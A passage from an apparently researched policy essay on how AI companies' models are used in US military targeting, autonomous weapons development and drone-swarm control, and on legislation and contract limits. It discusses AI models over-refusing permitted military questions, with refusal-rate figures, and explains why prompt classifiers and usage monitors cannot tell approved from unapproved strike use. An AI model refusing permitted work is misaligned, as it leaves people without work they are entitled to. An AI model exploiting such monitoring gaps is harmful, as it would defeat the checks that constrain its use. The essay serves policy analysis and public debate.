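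Both studies tested models that companies have since replaced several times, but newer ones haven't obviously become more cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play out simulated nuclear crises against one another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the 21 games.

These results don't show how often a model would make errors on a target list. Playing a president in an invented crisis is a different task from sorting forty vehicles by a commander's criteria, and the model's choices have no consequences that might restrain a person in that role. The most useful measurements would be simpler: how often a model puts a protected building on a list, how much the order changes when someone rewords the instructions, and how many mistakes an officer catches when working at different speeds. No public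 study seems to have measured these for the models and data that Maven uses, though the Pentagon may have done so in private.

### The case for relying on the officer

Defenders of this use can point out that an officer who approves a strike is answerable for it and can refuse. Amodei leaves such policy to military decision makers. He supported making American forces more effective, including by enabling them to hit more targets, because he thinks military strength deters wars and might protect Taiwan from a Chinese invasion.

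Better analysis could also spare civilians. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had relied on outdated maps and mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. A language model with access to recent images and reports could check every old file against newer evidence, a tedious job that human staffs tend to skip. If outdated data did cause the Minab strike, a model that had looked for signs of a school (a painted playground, children arriving each morning) might have prevented it. A prohibition on target recommendation would rule out this check as well as ranking targets.

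The argument accurately describes what the tools could do, but its weak point is the assumption that armies will use the time they save for checking. At a Stanford workshop in June, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who directed Project Maven, agreed that AI can give people more time for each decision, but worried that ambitious officers would use that time to make more decisions instead. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked, according to Manson and Chang. He also thought that putting Claude into Maven could dilute human judgment. His doubts carry some weight because he does not oppose military AI.

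Blaming outdated data may clear the model of having invented the target, but it also means that the officer approved the target without noticing that the file was old, which is the kind of approval that critics describe. The officer was there to catch mistakes that the system couldn't. The officer's approval therefore establishes who is responsible more reliably than it improves the choice of target. Company clauses that require only a person's decision ensure that someone is responsible, but leave the quality of the choice to the army.

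### What Congress might require

The Pentagon's directive doesn't cover software that isn't a weapon, and parts of Congress have tried to close that gap through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* (2026), a May draft, would give the Pentagon a year to revise the directive and write policy for AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The draft lists operational planning, target development, weaponeering (choosing a munition for a target) and engagement recommendation. Clark called this a "big change".

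These words would cover the officer with a list of forty launchers, whom neither the directive nor the Geneva definition covers. "Materially influence" might even cover a model that summarises 300 reports and omits the one that mentions children. The most likely loophole is the word "intended", because a commander could say that a general chatbot on the headquarters network was there to help with reading and that nobody meant it to influence strikes.

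The draft is much vaguer about what the policy must contain. The Pentagon would have to sort systems into categories, set rules for approval, testing and training, and make the systems auditable. But the draft calls only for requirements that are "appropriate" or "combat-effective", without setting minimums, and it wouldn't oblige the Pentagon to suspend existing programmes in the meantime. According to *The NDAA*, a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) from the research institute LawAI, a later version adds a firmer requirement for procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. With those procedures in place, investigators of a strike like Minab would at least know whom to question.

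The Senate committee's version is more detailed. Liang reports that, besides the supervision features and the senior review, it would ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon and would create a repository of failures and near misses. It would also essentially ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Under the directive's flexible reading of "appropriate", a careful commander could meet that standard, so the ban may forbid little that the Pentagon now allows.

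How the Senate rules treat target recommendation is uncertain. Liang notes that they largely follow a bill from the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would require review of any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as of autonomous weapons, which seems to cover Maven. But it exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". A Pentagon lawyer could argue that this exempts ranking software, though an opponent would answer that the list of exemptions applies only to kinds of autonomous weapon, as its opening words suggest.

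The bill also sorts everything it covers into two levels of risk. A weapon is in the higher level if its failure would endanger human life. Software is in the higher level if it uses certain private data, or if its failure would severely affect the department's ability to carry out the software's mission. This test doesn't mention civilians, though software that proposed schools as targets would presumably be failing at its mission. The only duty the bill imposes specifically on higher-risk software is a privacy assessment.

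Some of its other provisions would suit target lists better. Before fielding a system, officials would have to set up monitoring for changes in "data inputs" that could make it fail, and a target file that nobody has updated for years seems a fair example. But each review would stay valid for three years and also cover any "substantially similar variant". Companies release new models several times a year, and Hegseth wants them in military use within 30 days. During that three-year period, a new version of Claude would need another review only if it was not substantially similar to the one already reviewed.

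Three further bills deal with recommendations more directly:

- The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff, sets safety requirements for AI that would "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets". It covers such AI only in autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon systems, so a ranking program on a server could fall outside it.
- The U.S. Senate's *SAM AI Bill* (2026), from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, counts "intelligence support to lethal targeting" and decision support in time-sensitive operations among high-consequence uses, with no need for a weapon.
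- A House bill from two Democrats and a Republican would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that isn't AI for five years after it became law, as Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports.

The verification rule in the House bill matches the experiments most closely. It makes the officer check a separate source rather than think harder about the same screen, which people do badly. Much would depend on what counts as a separate source. If the officer checks the model's target against the database the model took it from, the check won't catch an outdated entry. A rule that required a recent and independent source would have had a better chance of saving the school, though it would have been slower.

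None of these provisions is law. The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, but a week earlier the Senate had failed to get enough votes to start debating its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's. There appeared to be no agreed final text by early December, so it is unclear whether the words "materially influence" will become law. Congress passes this bill every year, often late, and the negotiators can keep either chamber's wording, combine the two or drop both.

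Last year's defence act already covers some of this software. According to Basumallik and colleagues, a team must produce a standard way of assessing the Pentagon's AI models by June 2027 and apply it to every major system by January 2028. A system is major if it has at least 500 users a year, as Maven presumably does. But Congress set no minimum performance for the models, and the first compulsory assessments will come almost two years after the strikes on Iran.

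The military can also change its practice without a new law. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 on a revised targeting doctrine. Such a document could set a minimum time for reviewing a recommended target or require a second source, and it would bind staffs more directly than a company's contract does. Because the doctrine is classified, neither the public nor most of the companies' employees can tell whether it contains such rules.

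## Building autonomous weapons and directing them from outside

A model that ranks launchers is at least proposing targets, but a model can also help make an autonomous weapon possible without dealing with any particular target. It can write and test the weapon's software before the weapon exists, and it can pass a commander's orders to a group of drones that then find their own targets.

### Work done before the weapon exists

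The drone that hunts launchers over the valley needs a small onboard vision model that can tell a launcher from a fuel tanker in poor light. Engineers train such a model on thousands of labeled pictures. A general-purpose model could do much of the supporting work, such as labeling the pictures, writing the simulator, thinking up hard cases (a launcher under snow, a tanker outside a clinic) and sorting through the failures. The engineers then load the small model onto the drone, and the general-purpose model stays on its server.

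Labelling a drone's training data may affect who dies more than a summary or a ranking does. If the general-purpose model labels some tankers as launchers and nobody notices, the drone may learn the mistake and attack a tanker a year later, with no language model running nearby. The official definitions describe finished weapons, so a ban that used them wouldn't cover the labelling. A company that wants to stay out of this work has to mention development in its ban.

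| Rule | Building an autonomous weapon | Directing one from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy | Forbidden, including software and testing | Forbidden |
| Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon | Unclear; "in connection with" may cover it | Forbidden if humans are "entirely" out of the loop |
| OpenAI's usage policies | Forbidden | Forbidden as weapons "use" |
| OpenAI's Pentagon clause | Allowed, if the result passes tests | Forbidden only where a rule requires human control |
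| Google's Pentagon clause | Unclear whether "used for" includes building | "Should not", without appropriate oversight |
| Meta's Llama licence | Forbidden, except for exempt governments | The same |
| Amazon's AI policy | Allowed | Forbidden without human authorisation or control |

The public policies of Anthropic and OpenAI explicitly cover weapons development, but OpenAI's clause for the Pentagon does not. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* concluded that OpenAI's published language does not appear to meaningfully restrict the government from building fully autonomous weapons. This is plainly right about building in the literal sense. A Pentagon engineer may have GPT write the valley drone's software without triggering the limit on "directing" weapons.

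There is a decent case for leaving development out of a prohibition. Code that steers a drone between trees is also useful to a mountain rescue team, and engineers can test it whether a person or a model wrote it. However, help with development lasts longer than help with use. A company that objects to how an army uses its model can end the contract and cut off access to it, but the army keeps the code, the labelled pictures and the finished drone.

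Many AI companies also forbid customers to train other models on their models' outputs. The labels Claude has written for the drone's vision model are outputs, but the companies wrote these rules mainly against imitators. OpenAI's terms of use forbid developing models that compete with OpenAI, and a program that recognises missile launchers doesn't. Earlier versions of Anthropic's usage policy barred customers from training any AI model on Claude's outputs without permission, which would include the launcher recogniser. But Anthropic can give its permission in the same contract that lifts its weapons ban, and the rule doesn't cover ordinary code that engineers copy into the weapon.

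### Anthropic's offer of research

Amodei's offer of joint research to make frontier models more reliable for fully autonomous weapons was an offer to help develop such weapons. Anthropic made a more specific version of the offer when it entered a Pentagon contest for drone-swarm software early in 2026. *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a Bloomberg report syndicated by NDTV, cites an unnamed person familiar with the bid, who described a proposed joint programme on safely developing and evaluating autonomous weapons capabilities. Anthropic's public policy forbids its ordinary customers from doing such work.

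The offer suggests that Anthropic understood its exclusion as a limit on deploying such weapons that allowed research on them under agreed conditions. That fits Amodei's reasons better than a complete ban would. If the objection is that the models make too many mistakes, someone has to measure those mistakes, and the company that trains the model is well placed to do it. But the phrase "in connection with" in Anthropic's court brief is broad enough to cover research too, so the parties would presumably have needed to write an exception.

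Building autonomous weapons with general-purpose models would take a lot of work. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* compares the task with developing self-driving cars. Waymo spent years collecting driving data, and its cars still work only in limited, carefully mapped areas. General-purpose models would probably need similarly extensive training on battlefield data, as well as new evaluations and safety benchmarks. The defence start-ups that seem most willing to do this lack the resources of OpenAI or Anthropic.

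Such research would be hard to separate from weapon development. The researchers would measure how often Claude mistakes a tanker for a launcher, train it on the errors and measure again. If the error rate fell far enough, they would have both a research result and a component for a weapon. The joint programme would have needed its own safeguards, because research and early prototypes come before the Pentagon's senior review. Anthropic did not win a place in the contest.

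### The drone-swarm prize

On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon body for drones, opened a contest with prizes of up to $100 million. According to the DIU's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the Pentagon wants software that translates a commander's intent, given in speech, text or touch, into "machine execution" by a fleet of uncrewed vehicles. DAWG's director, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, wanted commanders to be able to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus.

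Part of the attraction is needing fewer people. CSIS reports that a single strike by one small piloted drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors and a commander who decides on the attack. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* describes the Pentagon's hope that any servicemember could give orders to a formation of drones.

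Software that directs a group of drones turns an order such as "search the valley, stay away from the village, finish by dawn" into an area, an exclusion zone and a deadline. It decides which drone searches which strip, reassigns the work if one crashes, and reports to the commander. A language model is well suited to interpreting the order and writing the reports, while older planning programs can assign the drones. The more of these jobs a general-purpose model does, the more directly it is involved in operating the weapon.

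OpenAI did not enter its own bid, but two defence companies whose bids the Pentagon selected had named it as a partner. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's technology was meant only to translate spoken commands into digital instructions. It would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have "targeting authority". NDTV adds that one of the bids, led by the vehicle software company Applied Intuition, placed the technology in "mission control".

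These limits apply to OpenAI's share of the work, not to the swarm as a whole. The Pentagon's plan for later phases of the contest includes "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". The last phrase is vague, but The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* takes the later phases to include acquiring and engaging targets. GPT could receive the order while another company's software finds and attacks the launchers, and the combined system would still be an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition. Michael Dodd, the Defense Innovation Unit's acting deputy director, said the layer between people and machines would "directly impact the lethality" of the systems, so the Pentagon, at least, doesn't regard the interface as incidental.

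Several defence officials wanted a similar boundary. According to The Decoder, they told Bloomberg that they were concerned about building generative AI into weapons platforms, and thought it important that such AI only translate commands and not control how the drones behave. But SpaceX and xAI, entrants that had agreed to merge, were reportedly working together on the entire project, not just the translation of commands.

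The boundary is also weaker when information flows back from the drones to the officer. Donovan insisted that the human, "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why. No officer can watch forty video feeds, so that understanding will come largely from the software's reports. If a language model condenses the feeds into "two launchers found, attacking now" and leaves out that one drone had trouble telling a launcher from a tanker, the officer has no reason to intervene. A model with no targeting authority would then strongly affect whether the officer stops an attack.

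Anthropic proposed a bigger role for Claude than OpenAI's partners reportedly planned for GPT. Claude would translate a commander's intent and also coordinate the fleet. One of the people who spoke to Bloomberg said Claude would not select targets autonomously or make weapons decisions. The same person said that although the work could ultimately produce lethal swarms, Anthropic did not think it would cross the company's red line, because a person could still monitor the system and stop it if necessary.

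That reasoning is some of the best evidence of what Anthropic's exclusion meant. A swarm that picks its own targets while a person watches with a stop button is an operator-supervised weapon, which Directive 3000.09 classifies as autonomous. Anthropic apparently regarded it as allowed, as Amodei's phrase "out of the loop entirely" implied. The source was anonymous and the bid is not public, so this evidence is weaker than a contract would be. But the company was prepared to act on a narrow reading of its exclusion in the same weeks that the Pentagon accused it of obstruction.

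Google advanced further than Anthropic in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest before withdrawing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) dates the withdrawal to 11 February, a few weeks after Google submitted its proposal. Records that Bloomberg saw refer to an internal ethics review before the decision, but Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. A spokesperson later said that the company wanted to concentrate on projects "where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. These explanations are compatible, but because Google did not publicly give an ethical reason, its withdrawal sets no principle that would bind it in a future contest.

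The Decoder described the contest as lasting six months, but it was still running in November. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays a Pentagon announcement of 19 November that the programme had advanced and that results would be public when it ended. The announcement does not show which AI models the remaining teams use, so OpenAI's planned role may have changed or disappeared.

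Demand for the software will probably grow whatever the result. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced a new four-star headquarters for drones and robots in September, and that a memo of 30 November plans for it to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. Max Strasiser, one of the two officials who signed the memo, also speaks for the orchestrator programme.

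### Whether the cloud keeps a model out of weapons

OpenAI's main technical argument, in its published answers about the Pentagon deal, is that powering a fully autonomous weapon "would require edge deployment", meaning a model on board the weapon. The reasoning is sound for some weapons. If jamming cuts the link to the valley drone, a model in a data centre can't help it tell a launcher from a tanker, and a weapon that fails whenever it loses its signal would be of little use against a capable enemy.

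Anthropic considered and rejected a similar arrangement in its last talks with the Pentagon, according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*. Under that arrangement, according to a passage from The Atlantic reproduced on the link blog skybrian, models in the cloud might synthesise intelligence before an operation but would not make decisions to kill. Anthropic replied that drones can now belong to mesh networks, which pass data between devices and to distant data centres. The Atlantic described the difference between cloud and edge as "less a wall and more of a gradient".

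Anthropic had the stronger argument, because an attack doesn't need a continuous link. A model in a data centre could choose a vehicle to attack and send the vehicle's position to a drone, which would need the connection only until the message arrived. Transformer notes that drones of the kind already used in Ukraine often combine a small vision model on a cheap onboard computer with software in the cloud. The small model classifies objects as targets or not, and everything else happens elsewhere. Such a system can find and attack something without a person involved, even if there is no frontier model on the drone.

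Some weapons never lose their link. A gun that guards an air base, for example, can be connected by cable, and a model in a data centre could choose its targets without breaking OpenAI's promise about edge devices.

The cloud argument also doesn't apply to weapons that a model helped to build, because GPT can stay in a data centre while code it wrote runs on a weapon in flight.

Open-weight models are another gap. Shortly before the Pentagon deal, StartupTalky's *OpenAI Selected for Voice-Control Technology in US Drone Swarm Challenge* relayed that OpenAI would supply its swarm partners with only an open-source model and help installing it, though it had not yet settled its agreements with them. The owner of an open-weight model can run it on any computer that is powerful enough, including one on a vehicle. A WIRED article summarised in CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the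 US Military* (2025) found that the American military and its contractors were interested in these models because they can use them securely, offline and with their own modifications. So the promise to stay in the cloud covers the models under the classified contract, but the swarm contest could have used a different OpenAI model without that restriction.

In December 2024, OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, an arms manufacturer, on defence against drones. Defense One (2024) reported that OpenAI's tools would become part of Lattice, Anduril's network software, and help operators assess drone threats faster. It thought the deal might be connected to a $100 million contract for "edge data integration". Some OpenAI employees doubted that the company could keep the work defensive, since Anduril also makes armed drones, but management said the partnership was limited to defence.

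Running a model in the cloud therefore excludes a small group of uses, those in which a large model must run on board a weapon that is out of contact. The important distinction among the remaining uses is whether a person must approve the model's choice before a weapon acts on it. A system can include or omit that step wherever the model runs.

### The argument that the software is the weapon

In their CSIS article on autonomy, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande say they think the Pentagon should stop treating the drone as the thing to define. They start from the directive's test, which depends on what a weapon does, not what it consists of, but which people apply to the object that flies. Software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike also selects and engages targets, and they expect it to do so soon without an operator in the loop. Their proposed definition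 therefore covers "any agent", whether it sits inside a munition or runs as software that commands munitions and directs a force.

Those who want the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the systems that direct it find support in NSPM-11. The memorandum treats AI as a "technology stack" of several layers and requires that people be able to monitor and correct AI systems, a requirement that covers more than munitions. If the definition covered only the drone, the rules on testing and accountability would not apply to the layer that makes the lethal decision.

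The proposal matters for the wording of company prohibitions. Suppose an army has a hundred drones that can only fly to a position and explode. None of them selects a target, so none is autonomous on its own. A language model at headquarters picks a hundred vehicles and sends the drones their positions, and nobody checks them. OpenAI's red line forbids using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", and Shoker emphasized the word "direct" when she quoted it in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*. A lawyer could ask which autonomous weapon the model is directing. Bondar and Mande would answer that the model itself is the autonomous weapon. A company that agreed with them would need to forbid its model from acting as an autonomous weapon as well as from directing others.

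Their evidence comes mostly from Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone and depends on software called Delta to keep track of them. Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now shares live video with AI analysis, distinguishes friendly from hostile units and stops drones from getting in each other's way. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod, and its drone units also use Glaz/Groza, which civilians developed.

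These systems are good evidence that wars now depend on such software, but not that it chooses targets by itself. According to Bondar and Mande, Delta helps people see and coordinate, and a commander still decides on each engagement. They expect the software to take over such decisions "eventually". Their main example of autonomy on the drone itself is the V2U, a Russian drone that they call fully autonomous. But they write in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy of this kind and that Russia has come closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, so the reader can't tell how autonomous the V2U is.

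The definition covers an agent that both selects and engages, so a designer could escape it by having one program choose the launchers and another send the firing order, although Bondar and Mande clearly want to cover the whole chain. Elsewhere they take a much broader view and would include any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could cover a program that books fuel deliveries for bombers.

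A wide definition would also give reviewers a lot more work. Two rounds of senior review, with another after every substantial change, are practical for a missile. But Delta grew one application at a time in response to soldiers' requests, and software that changes every few weeks would either wait for approval or be approved by people who hadn't looked at it closely. Bondar and Mande want the United States to experiment faster and consider indefinite caution itself a risk, so they would presumably dislike this result.

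A government can regulate software without classifying it as a weapon. The House committee's draft does this by leaving the definition of a weapon alone and setting separate duties for AI that would "materially influence" decisions about force. Scientific American judged the narrow definition of autonomous weapons, systems that select and engage targets without human supervision, to be manageable. Peter Asaro, a long-standing campaigner against killer robots, told the magazine that machine-made target lists concern him a great deal even though they fall outside that definition.

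Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to own an orchestration layer that works with every manufacturer's drones, partly to protect the system from "CEO-level decisions". They aren't proposing a prohibition, but the same definition in a company's usage policy would act as a ban, and a very broad one because it includes the word "capable".

A narrower clause could apply only when the model can send a strike order that no person has approved. It would cover the model with the hundred simple drones but not Delta's maps. It would also allow the model to schedule attacks on launchers that an officer has chosen, provided the drones reject any other target. But the approval step may be only a setting in software that the army controls, and somebody at headquarters could switch it off in the middle of a battle.

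## Whether a company can detect and stop a forbidden use

If someone switched off the approval step, a clause against unapproved strike orders would make a difference only if the company found out, recognised the use as forbidden, had a right to object, and could do something the army would notice. If any of these conditions failed, compliance with the clause would depend on the army's own discipline.

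### What a company can see

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's role on Pentagon systems was limited to handing over the model, and that the company couldn't see the department's prompts. A monitor ran alongside Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, and gave prompts a risk score, but it could not block anything and Anthropic had no access to the scores. The court did not say who could read them. If the Pentagon or a contractor kept the scores, an inspector with the right clearance could in principle review them.

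Amodei's remark that he knew of no operation the restrictions had obstructed is poor evidence that the military stayed within them, because a limit that exists only on paper does not obstruct an operation unless someone chooses to follow it.

The Pentagon reached Claude Gov through partners' platforms, such as Palantir's Maven, and the partners, not the Pentagon, had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. To learn about a particular strike, Anthropic would have had to ask the Pentagon or a contractor that wanted to keep the Pentagon as a customer.

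An Anthropic executive apparently questioned the use of Claude in an operation while talking to a software vendor, according to a declaration by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator. The court record doesn't establish whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or morality. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Michael still listed the questioning among his reasons for treating Anthropic as a security risk. Judge Lin rejected that reasoning and wrote that a vendor doesn't become an adversary by asking probing questions. Other suppliers may still have concluded that it is safer not to ask such questions.

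OpenAI should be able to see more of how its models are used, because it hosts them in the cloud and runs its own classifiers. On 28 February it said this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. A few days later its head of national security policy, Connie LaRossa, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. The article also mentions a three-month period for settling the technical mechanisms. OpenAI does not appear to have published how the verification works in practice, or how it changed after NSPM-11 restricted vendors' power to block their systems.

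The integrator problem may now apply to OpenAI too. In March a person familiar with its plans said that it was not working with Palantir on defence. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying on 10 September that Maven had moved off Claude months earlier, and that its users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Either OpenAI's plans had changed or its model reached Maven by another route. Either way, OpenAI's classifiers could check, at most, what Maven sends to the model and what the model returns. They would have no data on who approves a list, how long approval takes or where the list goes next, because Palantir's software handles those steps.

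### Why a classifier may miss the difference

Here, a classifier is a program that checks requests to a model, or the model's answers, and estimates whether they belong to a forbidden category. Suppose the request is to rank forty vehicles by how closely they resemble a missile launcher and return the positions of the top ten. At one headquarters an officer reviews the ten positions on a screen, while at another, software sends them straight to an artillery battery. The classifier receives the same text in both cases. A better classifier wouldn't help, because the difference is in how engineers have connected the model to other systems.

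Amodei gave much the same reason in the leaked message dismissing OpenAI's safeguards. He wrote that an AI model does not "know" whether there is a human in the loop. The same limit applies to the monitor on Claude Gov.

Classifiers can recognise some subjects fairly easily from a prompt's text, such as a request for a missile seeker's code or for help with fixing a grenade to a drone. A general ban on weapons work is therefore the easiest to enforce by reading prompts, but an army that wants a model for weapons-related work cannot accept it. The narrower exclusions that an army might accept depend on facts that prompts usually don't contain.

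A high volume of requests makes detection harder. Suppose a command sends 100,000 requests a day, and ten of them belong to strikes that nobody approves. If a classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one per cent of the others, reviewers would get about 1,000 flags a day, nine of them real. Reading more carefully would not help them find the nine, because the text looks the same as in the false alarms.

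OpenAI's cleared staff are better placed than its classifiers to detect a forbidden use. An engineer who helps to connect GPT to a targeting platform may well know whether the platform has an approval step, and may have built it. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) suggests that such close work is normal. The Intercept, which published it, sued to obtain more than 400 pages of paperwork on the contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025 to build military prototypes. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who read the terms, said that engineers work "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing.

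Reporting a breach is awkward for those engineers because their job is to make the system work. They may know how it worked when they installed it but not that somebody has since changed a setting. Secrecy rules may also stop them from describing what they saw to colleagues without clearance, who could include the executives deciding whether to end the contract. OpenAI has not said publicly how many cleared staff it has in this role, what they may inspect or whether they can halt anything.

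The integrator is the company best placed to tell the two headquarters apart. According to Amodei's message, Palantir offered both Anthropic and OpenAI a classifier that would supposedly block certain uses, and Amodei took the offer as a way to placate unhappy employees. That may be a little unfair, because Palantir's software could record whether an officer approved each target before an order went out, which the model's maker cannot do. But Palantir also sells to the Pentagon, which would have to agree to let another company see the record.

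### How often models refuse military requests

A model trained to refuse a request can do so without anyone at the company watching. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 31 public models refuse questions that soldiers might ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. US Army veterans, one of them with 20 years in the special forces, wrote the 221 questions. A program searched the answers for phrases such as "I can't", and another model then sorted the flagged answers into refusals, evasions and ignorance.

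| Public model | Answered (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 54.6 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 45.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2 | 45.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI, open-weight) | 3.0 | 97.0 |

The remaining answers were blank, evasive or claims of ignorance. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary military work, because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if the public ones look unusable. Companies have since replaced most of the tested models.

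The differences between models are still informative, because they don't match the differences between the companies' rules. Anthropic has one of the broadest public bans on weapons work, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered about eleven times as many questions as GPT-5.2, whose maker signed a Pentagon contract for "all lawful purposes". Settings also mattered, as one version of Grok refused 42 per cent of the questions when set to respond directly and 83 per cent when set to reason first. The models seem to have reacted to alarming subjects, but a soldier may need to know how terrorists build bombs in order to stay alive, and a harmless-sounding request to sort forty vehicles by shape could end in an unapproved strike.

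Government customers also want fewer refusals. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it advertised that these models refuse less when handling classified material. That same year, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to fix the problem, and Judge Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result. Government lawyers still cited the episode repeatedly in the litigation.

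OpenAI has promised not to give the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. The promise doesn't specify how often the version on classified networks will refuse requests. The Intercept headlined a companion article "The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No". A model with safety training could still refuse very little military work, and it probably should accept most of that work. Refusing an intelligence analyst's request because it contains the word "explosive" makes neither the analyst nor civilians safer.

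### The right to act, and the means

A company that finds a breach also needs a right to respond. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract, as with any contract, if the government violated the terms. Google seems to have less power to respond, since its reported terms deny it a veto. The Jerusalem Post noted that Reuters could not verify those terms, but according to Fortune (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have accepted similar ones. Microsoft and Amazon also host other companies' models in their clouds, so if a model's maker cannot object to a use, the host is unlikely to do so either.

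A right to terminate is hard to use when the evidence is classified. OpenAI would have to show that GPT had "independently" directed a weapon in a case where some rule required human control. The customer holds the logs, wrote the rule and could dispute both points. Termination is also a drastic response to a single incident at one headquarters. A company might reasonably prefer to raise the problem by phone, though Anthropic's experience suggests that this has its own risks.

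How a company can stop a forbidden use depends on who runs the model. Anthropic could not shut down a model the Pentagon already had. It could only withhold the next one, and the Pentagon could still use the old one to rank vehicles. OpenAI hosts its model, so it could presumably cut off access at once. But doing that during an operation could endanger soldiers, so OpenAI has good reason to hesitate, and the Pentagon has good reason to object to OpenAI having that power.

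The Pentagon has also reduced the effect of any one company's refusal. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, and that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved away from Anthropic by September. He had every reason to present the move as a success. Six weeks later, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) said it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement. If the replacement was worse, Anthropic's departure harmed the Pentagon. The next company to leave will probably do less harm, because rival models will already be running on the same networks.

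### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli military unit in 2025 is a rare public case of a large technology company enforcing its terms against an armed force. In May of that year, before the withdrawal, Microsoft (2025) reported that an internal review and an outside one had found no evidence that Israel's military had used Microsoft's Azure cloud or AI to harm people in Gaza, and no breach of the company's terms. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers, or in the government cloud that Israel's defence ministry ran with other providers.

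On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had used Azure to store and process vast numbers of intercepted phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. A Guardian article excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports that senior executives worried that some employees in Israel had concealed what they knew during the first review.

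On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees, company president Smith said it had reached the decision without opening any of the customer's files. The reviewers used Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents. The evidence they found included the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access without breaking its privacy commitments.

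Billing records were suited to detecting this violation because recordings of a population's phone calls take up an enormous amount of storage, and storage appears on a bill. A list of forty launchers takes up less space than a photograph, so these records would reveal very little about a forbidden use of a language model in targeting.

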